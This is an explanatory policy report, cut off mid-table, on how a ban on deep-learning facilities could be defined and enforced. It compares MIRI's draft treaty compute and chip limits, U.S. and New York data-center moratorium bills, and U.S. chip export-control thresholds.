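# Enforcing a Ban on Deep-Learning Facilities: Definition, Detection and Closure

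## What would a ban on deep-learning facilities prohibit?

A ban on deep-learning facilities is a law or treaty that restricts the computing sites where developers train and run neural networks. Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. A computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers in a program, called parameters, until the program's output fits the examples it receives. Politicians, campaigners and researchers use "ban" for quite different measures. Some would close the largest sites, some would only stop new construction, and some would leave the chips running under inspection but forbid large training runs.

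### Chips, training and inference

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both, but a ban on training would leave AI systems roughly as capable as they are now, while a ban on inference would shut down the AI products that people already use.

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it takes. They measure hardware speed in operations per second, and commonly compare it with that of the H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

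Large models need many chips because training one on only a few would take years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips work at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, which is optimistic. A run of 10^24 operations is no longer large. MIRI estimates in its *Summary* of the same proposal that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations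 would take 16 chips 20 years and 10,000 chips less than 12 days.

Those chips normally sit close together and constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training takes far more bandwidth between chips than inference does. A large cluster also needs a large power supply, and it needs strong cooling because nearly all the electricity the chips draw turns into heat. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on these traits when he drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which defines an AI site partly by liquid cooling and by server racks that can receive 20 kilowatts or more. This physical bulk makes a ban on facilities conceivable. Software is much harder to monitor, so MIRI proposes to control the hardware.

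### Closing the large clusters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of MIRI, made the first prominent call for closure in an article published by TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted the authorities to shut down every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100), track every GPU sold, and set a limit on training computation that would fall as algorithms improved.

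Such a ban would shut down large computing clusters on its first day. Yudkowsky gave no figure for "large" and did not treat inference separately, but closing these clusters would end the chatbots and other services that run on them as well as the training of new models there. Small machines would keep running, and training below the limit on computing power would continue.

His reason is that he expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under present conditions. He thinks that nobody will get a second attempt after a failed first one, and that a laboratory cannot calculate in advance when it will cross the critical line. If he is right, losing today's chatbots matters little by comparison. Anyone who thinks the danger is much lower will see the ban as a very large and certain loss in exchange for a speculative benefit, and arguments about enforcement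 will not settle that dispute.

Yudkowsky wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In notes he added over the following days, he acknowledged that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that threatening outsiders would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

One advantage of closure for enforcement is that it can delay a country that later defies the ban. Scher and colleagues, who chose a milder measure, concede that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that supply them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The delay would be much shorter if a closure left the chips in their racks, because the owner could switch the cluster back on.

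### Freezing construction

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a narrower measure on 25 March 2026. If enacted, the U.S. Senate bill would immediately bar anyone in the United States from starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". Work on half-built sites would have to stop, but finished sites could continue training and inference at any scale on the chips they already have.

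How strict the freeze would be after that depends on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define. AI chips typically last only a few years. If replacing old chips with faster ones counts as an upgrade, the running sites would slowly fall behind; if it doesn't, they could keep adding capacity in their existing buildings. The freeze has no end date. It lifts only after Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers and electricity customers, and give affected communities a say over each site. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

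The sponsors give broader reasons than Yudkowsky's. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", and cites surveillance, sexual deepfakes, lost jobs and rising electricity bills as well as the future of humanity. Many voters who back a freeze have more local concerns. Of roughly 45 data-center measures on local ballots in November 2026, about 33 restrictive ones passed, and the main worries were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). A construction freeze addresses those concerns well, but it does much less about superintelligence because the largest existing clusters can keep training models.

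Congress has not passed the bill. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Some states have already acted. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced a one-year moratorium, according to campaigners in Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more.

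The most common objection is that a national ban would give the lead to other countries, above all China. The economist Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, acknowledges that the American lead is large. By his figures, 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. But he thinks how fast countries add capacity matters more than how much they already have, and that China builds faster. He writes that a 100-megawatt site takes under twelve months there, compared with about 24 in the United States. However, he also says limited access to advanced chips holds China back, and faster construction does not solve that problem. His argument therefore depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make, which he does not estimate.

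Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes both a building freeze and a wider halt to AI development. In an essay of 30 November 2026, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes at length, he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does favor slowing development through safety tests and waiting periods.

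The sponsors answer the race objection with an export ban. The bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that broad, so the ban would initially cover most of the world. It would also prevent American companies from shipping their chips to new sites abroad, but it would not restrict the chips that China makes for itself.

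Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A construction freeze would presumably shrink the American lead more slowly, since American companies could go on training at the sites they have.

### Keeping the chips and limiting the training

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that starts from the race problem. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and other states would join it. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because people already hold copies of many powerful models, further training of models that predate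 the treaty would have a separate cap of 10^23.

Training of frontier models would end on the first day, since the limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train leading models even in 2025. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Large data centers could stay in place and in private ownership, but within 120 days every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to inspectors. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track each one. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

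This milder regime comes close to closure because it requires owners to power off any chips that inspectors cannot confirm are doing only permitted work. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to report reliably on their own use are two to five years away, so verification would at first depend on people, cameras and meters at the site. How much inference continued in the first months would depend on how many inspectors the coalition could train and send.

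The draft restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, and below one after three, to give the same protection. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

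They acknowledge that their plan would forgo benefits from better AI, end the American technological lead, let secrets leak through inspections, and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

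Letting inference continue under the ban is safe only if existing models cannot do much to help build more dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, so at least one leading developer now treats running models as part of the danger.

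Another pair of American bills would limit training without a treaty. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile account, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on all training and modification of systems that took 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal department has issued safety rules. The bills target models and the people who make them, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Officials would still have to know what the large clusters are computing to catch a violator.

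### What "enforceable" means

No law is perfectly obeyed, and a ban on deep-learning facilities does not have to be. A hobbyist who keeps a few banned chips in a garage breaks the rule without defeating its purpose. Here, a ban counts as enforceable if violations are hard to commit at a dangerous scale, the authorities are likely to detect them, and someone can stop them in time.

To act in time, enforcers must notice and halt a violation within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, once it defies the ban, to reach the result that the ban exists to prevent. If the owner of a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents expelled the inspectors and started training, the site would complete 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. A run of that size would not necessarily produce anything catastrophic, and nobody knows what size would, but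 a ban that leaves large clusters intact gives little warning.

How many violations are acceptable depends on the ban's purpose. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. They would not accept a similar record for superintelligence, because they think a single successful attempt to build it anywhere could be fatal. Someone who wants a freeze to hold down electricity bills, or to give legislators a few years to act, can accept a fair number of violations.

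Meeting the same test therefore involves a different task under each measure. To break a construction freeze, a company has to put up a large building over a year or two, in view of its neighbors and its power utility. To break a closure order, it has to keep a powered cluster secret. Under inspection, a violation may take only a day or so, in a building whose address the authorities already have.

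## What counts as a deep-learning facility?

Before officials can close, freeze or inspect deep-learning facilities, they need a rule for deciding which buildings the law covers. If the rule is too broad, inspectors waste time on harmless sites and hospitals and web hosts join the opposition, but if it is too narrow, dangerous training can continue legally. Lawmakers and researchers have defined these facilities by their purpose, how much electricity they can use, how many chips they hold, and the size of the training runs that take place there. Most drafts combine at least two of these criteria.

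### Purpose

Defining a deep-learning facility as any site used for deep learning would include almost any large data center. Email hosts filter spam with neural networks, and banks use them to spot fraudulent payments. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition of AI in their draft treaty may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They still prefer a broad definition, arguing that if a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might switch to new methods that it doesn't cover.

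Exemptions by purpose create the opposite problem. New York Governor Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 of July 14, 2026, pauses state environmental permits for large data centers. According to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the order exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The exemption extends to Empire AI, a consortium that provides AI computing to the state's universities. Exempting public research is reasonable in an order about electricity and water, but it would leave a serious gap in a ban on dangerous training, because a university's chips can train the same models as a company's.

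The order may also miss some private AI companies. Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) says the order covers data centers that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery to third parties around the clock. If that paraphrase is accurate, a company that trains its own models on its own chips could argue that the order doesn't apply because it serves no third party. Such a company's site would be among the first that a ban on training needs to cover.

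Purpose is also hard to check, because the same chips can simulate the weather in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and the building looks the same from outside. To determine a site's purpose, an inspector must either trust the operator or examine what the machines are running.

### Electrical power

Power is much easier to check, because utilities meter it and a large site needs a grid connection or its own generators. S.9144, a bill in the New York State Senate, would stop all new state and local permits for data centers "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more" whose main business is data processing, storage, web hosting or similar services. The bill doesn't test for AI use, so it would cover a film-streaming site that could draw 25 megawatts but not a 19-megawatt site full of AI chips.

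New York politicians proposed three power thresholds within a few months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) defines a data center as a site with a peak demand of one megawatt or more, but its one-year moratorium applies only to sites of 20 megawatts or more. The act excludes research sites controlled by public institutions. The Legislature passed the measure in June, according to its sponsor's announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In July, Hochul's order set the threshold at 50 megawatts, as the law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

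A high megawatt threshold suits the problem she was trying to solve, which was the load on the grid. Megawatts measure that load directly, and the largest projects add the most of it per permit. Projects with nearly 12 gigawatts of demand were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

Limits on electricity use measure training capacity only indirectly, and the measure gets looser over time. If the next generation of chips performs twice as many operations for the same electricity, a site just below the limit can train twice as fast and remain legal. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit to hold computing capacity steady.

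The wording of a power limit also affects when it applies. Suppose a company wires a building for 60 megawatts but installs machines that draw only 15. S.9144 would cover the building from the start, because it is "capable of using" more than 20 megawatts. Under a test of peak demand, officials might have to wait until the company installed more machines, so the capacity test is better for enforcement.

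### The definition in the U.S. Senate bill

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4214, combines purpose with power. Under section 3(a), an AI data center consists of the buildings, equipment and "other stationary items, such as server racks" on a single site or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The site must also meet one of two conditions:

- someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
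- it has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid, by piping it to individual components or submerging them.

Since either condition is enough, a site below 20 megawatts is exempt only if it doesn't work "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The phrase could refer to the size of the model, the number of people who use it, or the amount of hardware. A bank that runs a tiny fraud-detection model on billions of payments would work at scale if the test were use, but not if it were model size. The opposite would be true of a university that trains a fairly large model used only within one department. The bill gives no agency express authority to define the phrase, so a court might have to do so after a company had already built its facility.

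The same phrase also determines how far the export ban reaches, because the ban covers hardware for AI data centers and for any other training or deployment of AI models "at scale". The bill counts nearly all chips, computers and networking equipment as "computing infrastructure hardware", so customs officers would need to know what "at scale" means before they could tell whether an ordinary shipment of servers was legal.

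The condition based on power and equipment is more concrete, but it doesn't depend on whether a facility is used for AI. It would cover a large scientific supercomputer with liquid cooling even if it never trained a neural network. It may also cover a 25-megawatt web-hosting site with one high-power rack, because the text refers to the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts to "a single server rack". Yet a very large site could avoid this condition if it used air cooling and spread its chips thinly over many racks, and only the phrase "at scale" would then cover it.

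The 20-megawatt total also depends on where a site ends. The bill adds together sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". If a fiber-optic cable counts as a connection, all the data centers that a cloud company has linked across the country could form a single site, and the freeze would cover even the smallest. If "connected" means physically touching, a company could avoid the freeze by dividing a project between halls a few streets apart, each below 20 megawatts. The second reading seems more natural next to "contiguous" and "adjacent".

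Common control raises a similar problem. New York's S.9144 and the federal bill describe a site in closely similar terms, but only S.9144 defines control, as the power to direct another entity's management, whether through shares, a contract or other means. Two neighboring companies that belong to different investors but work for the same AI developer under long contracts might therefore count as one site under S.9144 and as two under the federal bill.

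The bill treats a building with many tenants as one site if one landlord owns it. This stops a developer from avoiding the limit by renting space under several names. But it could also place a small web host inside an "artificial intelligence data center" because of what its neighbors have installed.

To sort out such cases, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. The Secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on every covered site, including its energy and water use, noise, wages and financing. The list doesn't include the number of chips or the training runs, which are the best evidence of whether a site works at scale, so officials would have to ask for those separately.

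### When new chips count as an upgrade

Sanders's bill leaves open whether replacing old chips counts as "upgrading". According to the findings in S.9144, AI hardware lasts two to five years. If every replacement counted, most existing sites would run out of working chips within about five years, and the freeze would gradually close them.

The wording of Sanders's bill supports both readings. Its definition of a data center includes "equipment" and "server racks", so someone who installs better equipment has arguably upgraded the data center. However, another clause requires that affected communities be able to approve or reject each upgrade after the moratorium ends. That requirement fits a major building project much better than the replacement of a failed circuit board, and Congress is very unlikely to want a public vote on every such repair.

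A court might compromise by allowing like-for-like repairs but forbidding faster chips. This would still cause trouble after a few years, because manufacturers stop selling old models and the only available replacement may be faster.

The status of converted data centers is also unclear. An older 25-megawatt site with low-power racks and air cooling isn't an AI data center under the power condition, but it becomes one when its owner installs liquid cooling. The owner could say that they neither constructed a new AI data center nor upgraded an existing one, because the building was not an AI data center when the work began.

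New York's measures depend on permits instead. The *Responsible Data Center Development Act* exempts changes to existing permits. MeriTalk reports that Hochul's order covers expansions as well as new sites but does not affect local permits. Relying on permits makes the rules easier to apply, but an operator who replaces old chips with faster ones inside a finished building may not need a new environmental permit.

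A cap on each site's total computing capacity would avoid the argument over "upgrading", because operators could replace any equipment as long as the total did not rise. Scher and colleagues go further and propose tracking the chips themselves. Under their draft, a government would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction, which would make it hard to hide a working chip by reporting it as scrap.

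### Chip capacity

Counting chips comes closer to what matters for training. The MIRI draft scores each chip by multiplying its speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with, then converts the score into H100-equivalents. An H100 scores 15,824 on 16-bit numbers. It performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its score stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't make a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed in a different format.

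The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. A covered chip cluster must be in a declared facility.

The memory limit is a later addition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counted only computing capacity. Scher and colleagues say the memory limit is meant to prevent developers from illegally training a model across many small sites. It can considerably reduce the number of chips that form a covered cluster. Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would be enough, compared with 17 H100s. The limit also covers machines that have a lot of memory because their owners run large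 finished models on them.

Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between the machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together.

Physical co-location is the easiest test to check. One of the draft's examples is three H100 servers in the same building with eight chips each, or 24 in total. Two such servers would have 16 chips, which is exactly the limit and therefore legal. Ownership doesn't matter, so three unrelated companies that each rented space for one server in the same hall would together have a covered cluster, even if their machines never exchanged data. The draft doesn't specify whether "physically co-located" means in the same room, building or campus. A warehouse full of boxed chips seems to count too, which is sensible because the owner could install them later.

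The bandwidth test covers chips in separate buildings that share a fast connection. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people are unlikely to exceed it by accident. An inspector can read a link's capacity from the equipment, but the draft should state whether the limit applies to that capacity or to the traffic the link carries.

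The joint-workload test applies to chips that cooperate over slower links. It is the hardest to enforce because it depends on how the owners use the chips. The same machines could become a covered cluster, or stop being one, without any physical change. To support the test, the draft bars owners from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring and from breaking up existing clusters to escape the limit. Officials would need some record of where the chips had been to apply either rule.

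The basic wording also has a gap. A covered cluster can be "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the three tests apply only to the words "networked cluster". Read literally, the definition covers 17 H100s that one company keeps in 17 different cities. This is almost certainly unintended, since smaller groups of chips may stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines them, and diplomats would have to fix the wording.

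They would also have to decide what an AI chip is. The draft covers chips designed mainly for AI and may include others that people can "effectively" repurpose. It leaves the details to an annex. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. This makes gaming cards a difficult case for any capacity limit.

A capacity limit will cover many harmless sites, such as an animation studio that renders films on 24 H100s. Under the MIRI draft, the studio would have to accept monitoring and might have to move its chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. Under a closure order with the same limit, it would lose the chips. A very low limit is therefore easier to justify for monitoring than for closure.

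### The training run

A ban could also restrict training itself, regardless of the facility where it happens. The MIRI draft does this by limiting the training of a new model to 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues put the limit a little lower than the computation that developers had spent on nearly leading models by August 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took 3×10^24 operations. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. They would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

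The draft's definition of training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It excludes writing a better prompt for a finished model. Officials would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by using numbers with fewer bits.

This line comes closest to the danger MIRI has in mind, but it would still forbid a harmless large model unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception. It would also permit a smaller run that used much better algorithms, as well as methods that make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Article IV sets its limits for each run and gives no rule for adding up several rounds of training on the same model, so the real limit on a model could be well above the one in the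 text.

The main difficulty in finding and closing facilities is that a training run can begin in a building after the inspector leaves. Scher and colleagues therefore use the size of the run to define what is illegal, and the number of chips to define which buildings inspectors must be able to enter.

### Why 16 chips?

The two limits are meant to work together. 16 H100s would take an estimated two years to perform 10^24 operations, which is too slow to make an illegal run practical. They can reach 10^22, the reporting threshold, in about a week, but hobbyists are unlikely to do that by accident. Scher and colleagues think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk as long as the treaty also restricts research.

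They also wanted to leave ordinary people alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are difficult to find, and they expect even a limit of 16 to be challenging. They still don't regard the number as final. The earlier draft notes that 16 is twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say the treaty's technical body might have to reduce the limit to eight.

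A commenter on the proposal argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too strict and suggested about 64. The largest training runs at the time used about 5×10^26 operations, which the commenter calculated would take 16 H100s 1,981 years. Because those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter thought a ban could safely allow somewhat larger clusters. By the same calculation, a limit of about 64 H100s would keep people from matching those runs for about 50 years, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient in the meantime.

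MIRI's researchers replied that the disagreement came largely from the choice of target. They want to prevent training runs above 10^24 operations, which is 1/500 of the commenter's figure. They added that 8-bit training roughly doubles the speed. On their assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about six months, and a determined group could easily wait that long.

The commenter's figure of 50 years also depends on very slow progress in algorithms. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold gain takes about two years, and a limit four times as strict adds about 15 months. The choice between a limit of 16 and one of 64 therefore matters less than whether governments can restrict research on algorithms.

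### Twenty megawatts compared with 16 chips

The power limits in American bills and the chip limit in the MIRI draft are very far apart. To compare them, suppose that each H100 draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, though the real figure varies by site. A site just under 20 megawatts could then hold about 16,700 H100s. The times below use MIRI's assumption that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

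| Chips (H100s) | Power | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 kW | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 64 | 77 kW | 1.8 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 16,700 | 20 MW | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 41,700 | 50 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

The 20-megawatt site is about a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit, and it could complete a prohibited run in 17 hours. If each H100 drew twice as much power as assumed, the site would hold about 8,300 of them and the run would still take only 34 hours. Large clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns than small ones, but even at a quarter of the assumed efficiency the run would take less than three days.

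A law that relied only on a 20-megawatt limit would therefore leave a lot of training capacity untouched. A facility just under that limit could complete a run of 5×10^26 operations, the commenter's figure for the largest runs, in slightly less than a year. Just under Hochul's limit of 50 megawatts, the same run would take less than five months. Both limits are reasonable for a law about the electricity grid, but Sanders also wants to slow AI development, and his bill can do that below 20 megawatts only through the words "at scale".

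The MIRI limit has the opposite weakness. The sixteen H100s that MIRI would let a person keep without inspection draw about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars, so an electricity meter would not reveal them. By coincidence, Sanders's bill uses a similar figure, 20 kilowatts, to identify a single AI rack, and one such rack could hold all sixteen.

Governments could start with a higher limit and lower it in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which owners would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. If each chip accounts for 1.2 kilowatts, a site with 10,000 H100s draws 12 megawatts, so even this early stage would cover some sites below the 20-megawatt threshold in the American bills. Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual approach would give states more opportunity to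 hide chips before the lower limits took effect.

Any fixed number would also need revision as chips and algorithms improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Congress would have to pass another law to change the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's bill.

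## Can the hardware be told apart from other computing equipment?

Inspectors who count AI chips must be able to tell them apart from other chips, which is easy in the clearest cases. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI chips look quite different from phone chips at the factory, because they have specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed right beside the processor. Gaming cards, workstations and scientific supercomputers are harder to classify because they can all train neural networks.

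### Why one chip does so many jobs

At each layer of a neural network, the computer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of parameters and adds up the products. The results within a layer don't depend on each other, so thousands of small arithmetic units can calculate them at the same time. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has far fewer units, each better at long chains of varied instructions.

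Graphics chips had a design that suited deep learning before it became popular. To draw one frame of a game, a card works out where many thousands of points appear on the screen and then colors millions of pixels, mostly without needing one pixel's color to calculate another's. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the same equations to each one, and many physics simulations split up in much the same way. National Law Review's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) lists scientific computing and large-scale data processing alongside machine learning as ordinary uses of data center GPUs.

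Designers adapt chips to particular markets. Data-center chips have more memory and faster links to other chips, gaming cards have video outputs, and chips for science have fast circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks rarely need. These features affect how well a chip does each job but seldom prevent it from doing any of them.

Because of this overlap, Scher and colleagues count total capacity. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI, whatever the owner bought them for. Their examples of covered clusters include a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips, which Google designed for AI, and "every supercomputer". Some supercomputers contain only CPUs, which the draft's definition of AI chips would cover only if people could "effectively" repurpose them. The supercomputer example is therefore broader than the rule, and the operator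 of a CPU-only machine could reasonably dispute it.

### How U.S. export controls define the chips

The United States has taken a narrower approach since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced computing chips to China. The rules have to define these chips in a way that a customs officer can apply without knowing how the buyer will use them.

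The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the score that the MIRI draft converts into H100-equivalents:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. The factor of two is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and the bit length is that of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion of these steps each second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The formula excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

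The strictest category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). That is less than a third of an H100's TPP. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the category if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by the area of its silicon, is high. Without this second test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same quality.

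Gaming cards posed a problem because the best of them are powerful enough to matter for AI. BIS dealt with this partly through a license exception that depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* that BIS corrected its rules without clarifying this phrase.

Classifying hardware by how it is marketed makes some sense for exports, since a company that sells gaming cards to shops has a different business from one that sells servers by the thousand. But it would work badly in a ban on facilities, because the seller writes the marketing and a buyer can still install gaming cards in a data center. An inspector who finds a rack full of them needs to know what they can do, and can't learn that from their packaging.

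BIS has also shifted the burden of proof to chip factories. They must presume that certain advanced chips belong in category 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless BIS trusts the designer or the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. The presumption makes it harder to disguise an AI chip, but it also affects legitimate companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, under the same rule, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", and those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

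### Designing chips to fit the rules

Chip makers can design chips to fall just under a numerical limit. One of the tests in the 2022 rules was the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so a maker could keep the processor at full strength, slow down the links, and sell the chip legally. Slower links reduce performance somewhat in large training runs, where the chips exchange data constantly, but much less in work that needs only a few chips.

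BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used performance density instead and replaced the original four-part entry with simpler categories. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the new rules also created a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the density limit but "contravene the original intention of the rule". Exporters of such chips must notify the government before exporting them, and BIS can restrict the chips later.

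The gray zone makes it riskier to design a chip that just satisfies the rules, because the maker could lose its market after paying for the design. It also means honest companies can't be sure what is legal. Revising a rule doesn't recover chips already delivered under the old one. This matters less for a ban on facilities than for export controls, because inspectors could reclassify a chip that is already in a rack, if they know where it is.

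A more recent rule blocks the same tactic by covering only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain exports to China and began to review them case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A company therefore can't use the new policy to sell a chip that it designs later to fit just under these limits.

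The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each batch before export and confirm its speed, memory and links. Inspectors under a ban could use the same method to check an owner's inventory. A laboratory can measure what a chip can do, which is all a capacity limit requires, but it can't determine what the chip will compute.

These limits also reflect trade policy. The United States now considers selling China chips with a third more processing performance than an H100, although it classifies chips with less than a third of an H100's performance as sensitive. A government enforcing a ban would face similar pressure from chip makers to relax its definition.

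### From single chips to total capacity

Under the newest American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license to send controlled chips to any data center that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS (2026) presents this as a way to stop restricted companies from using American chips remotely. The rule replaced one from January 2025 that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide but that BIS had declined to enforce.

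Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for their own limits, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the largest that the MIRI draft would allow, in about 15 days. The limits compare as follows:

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
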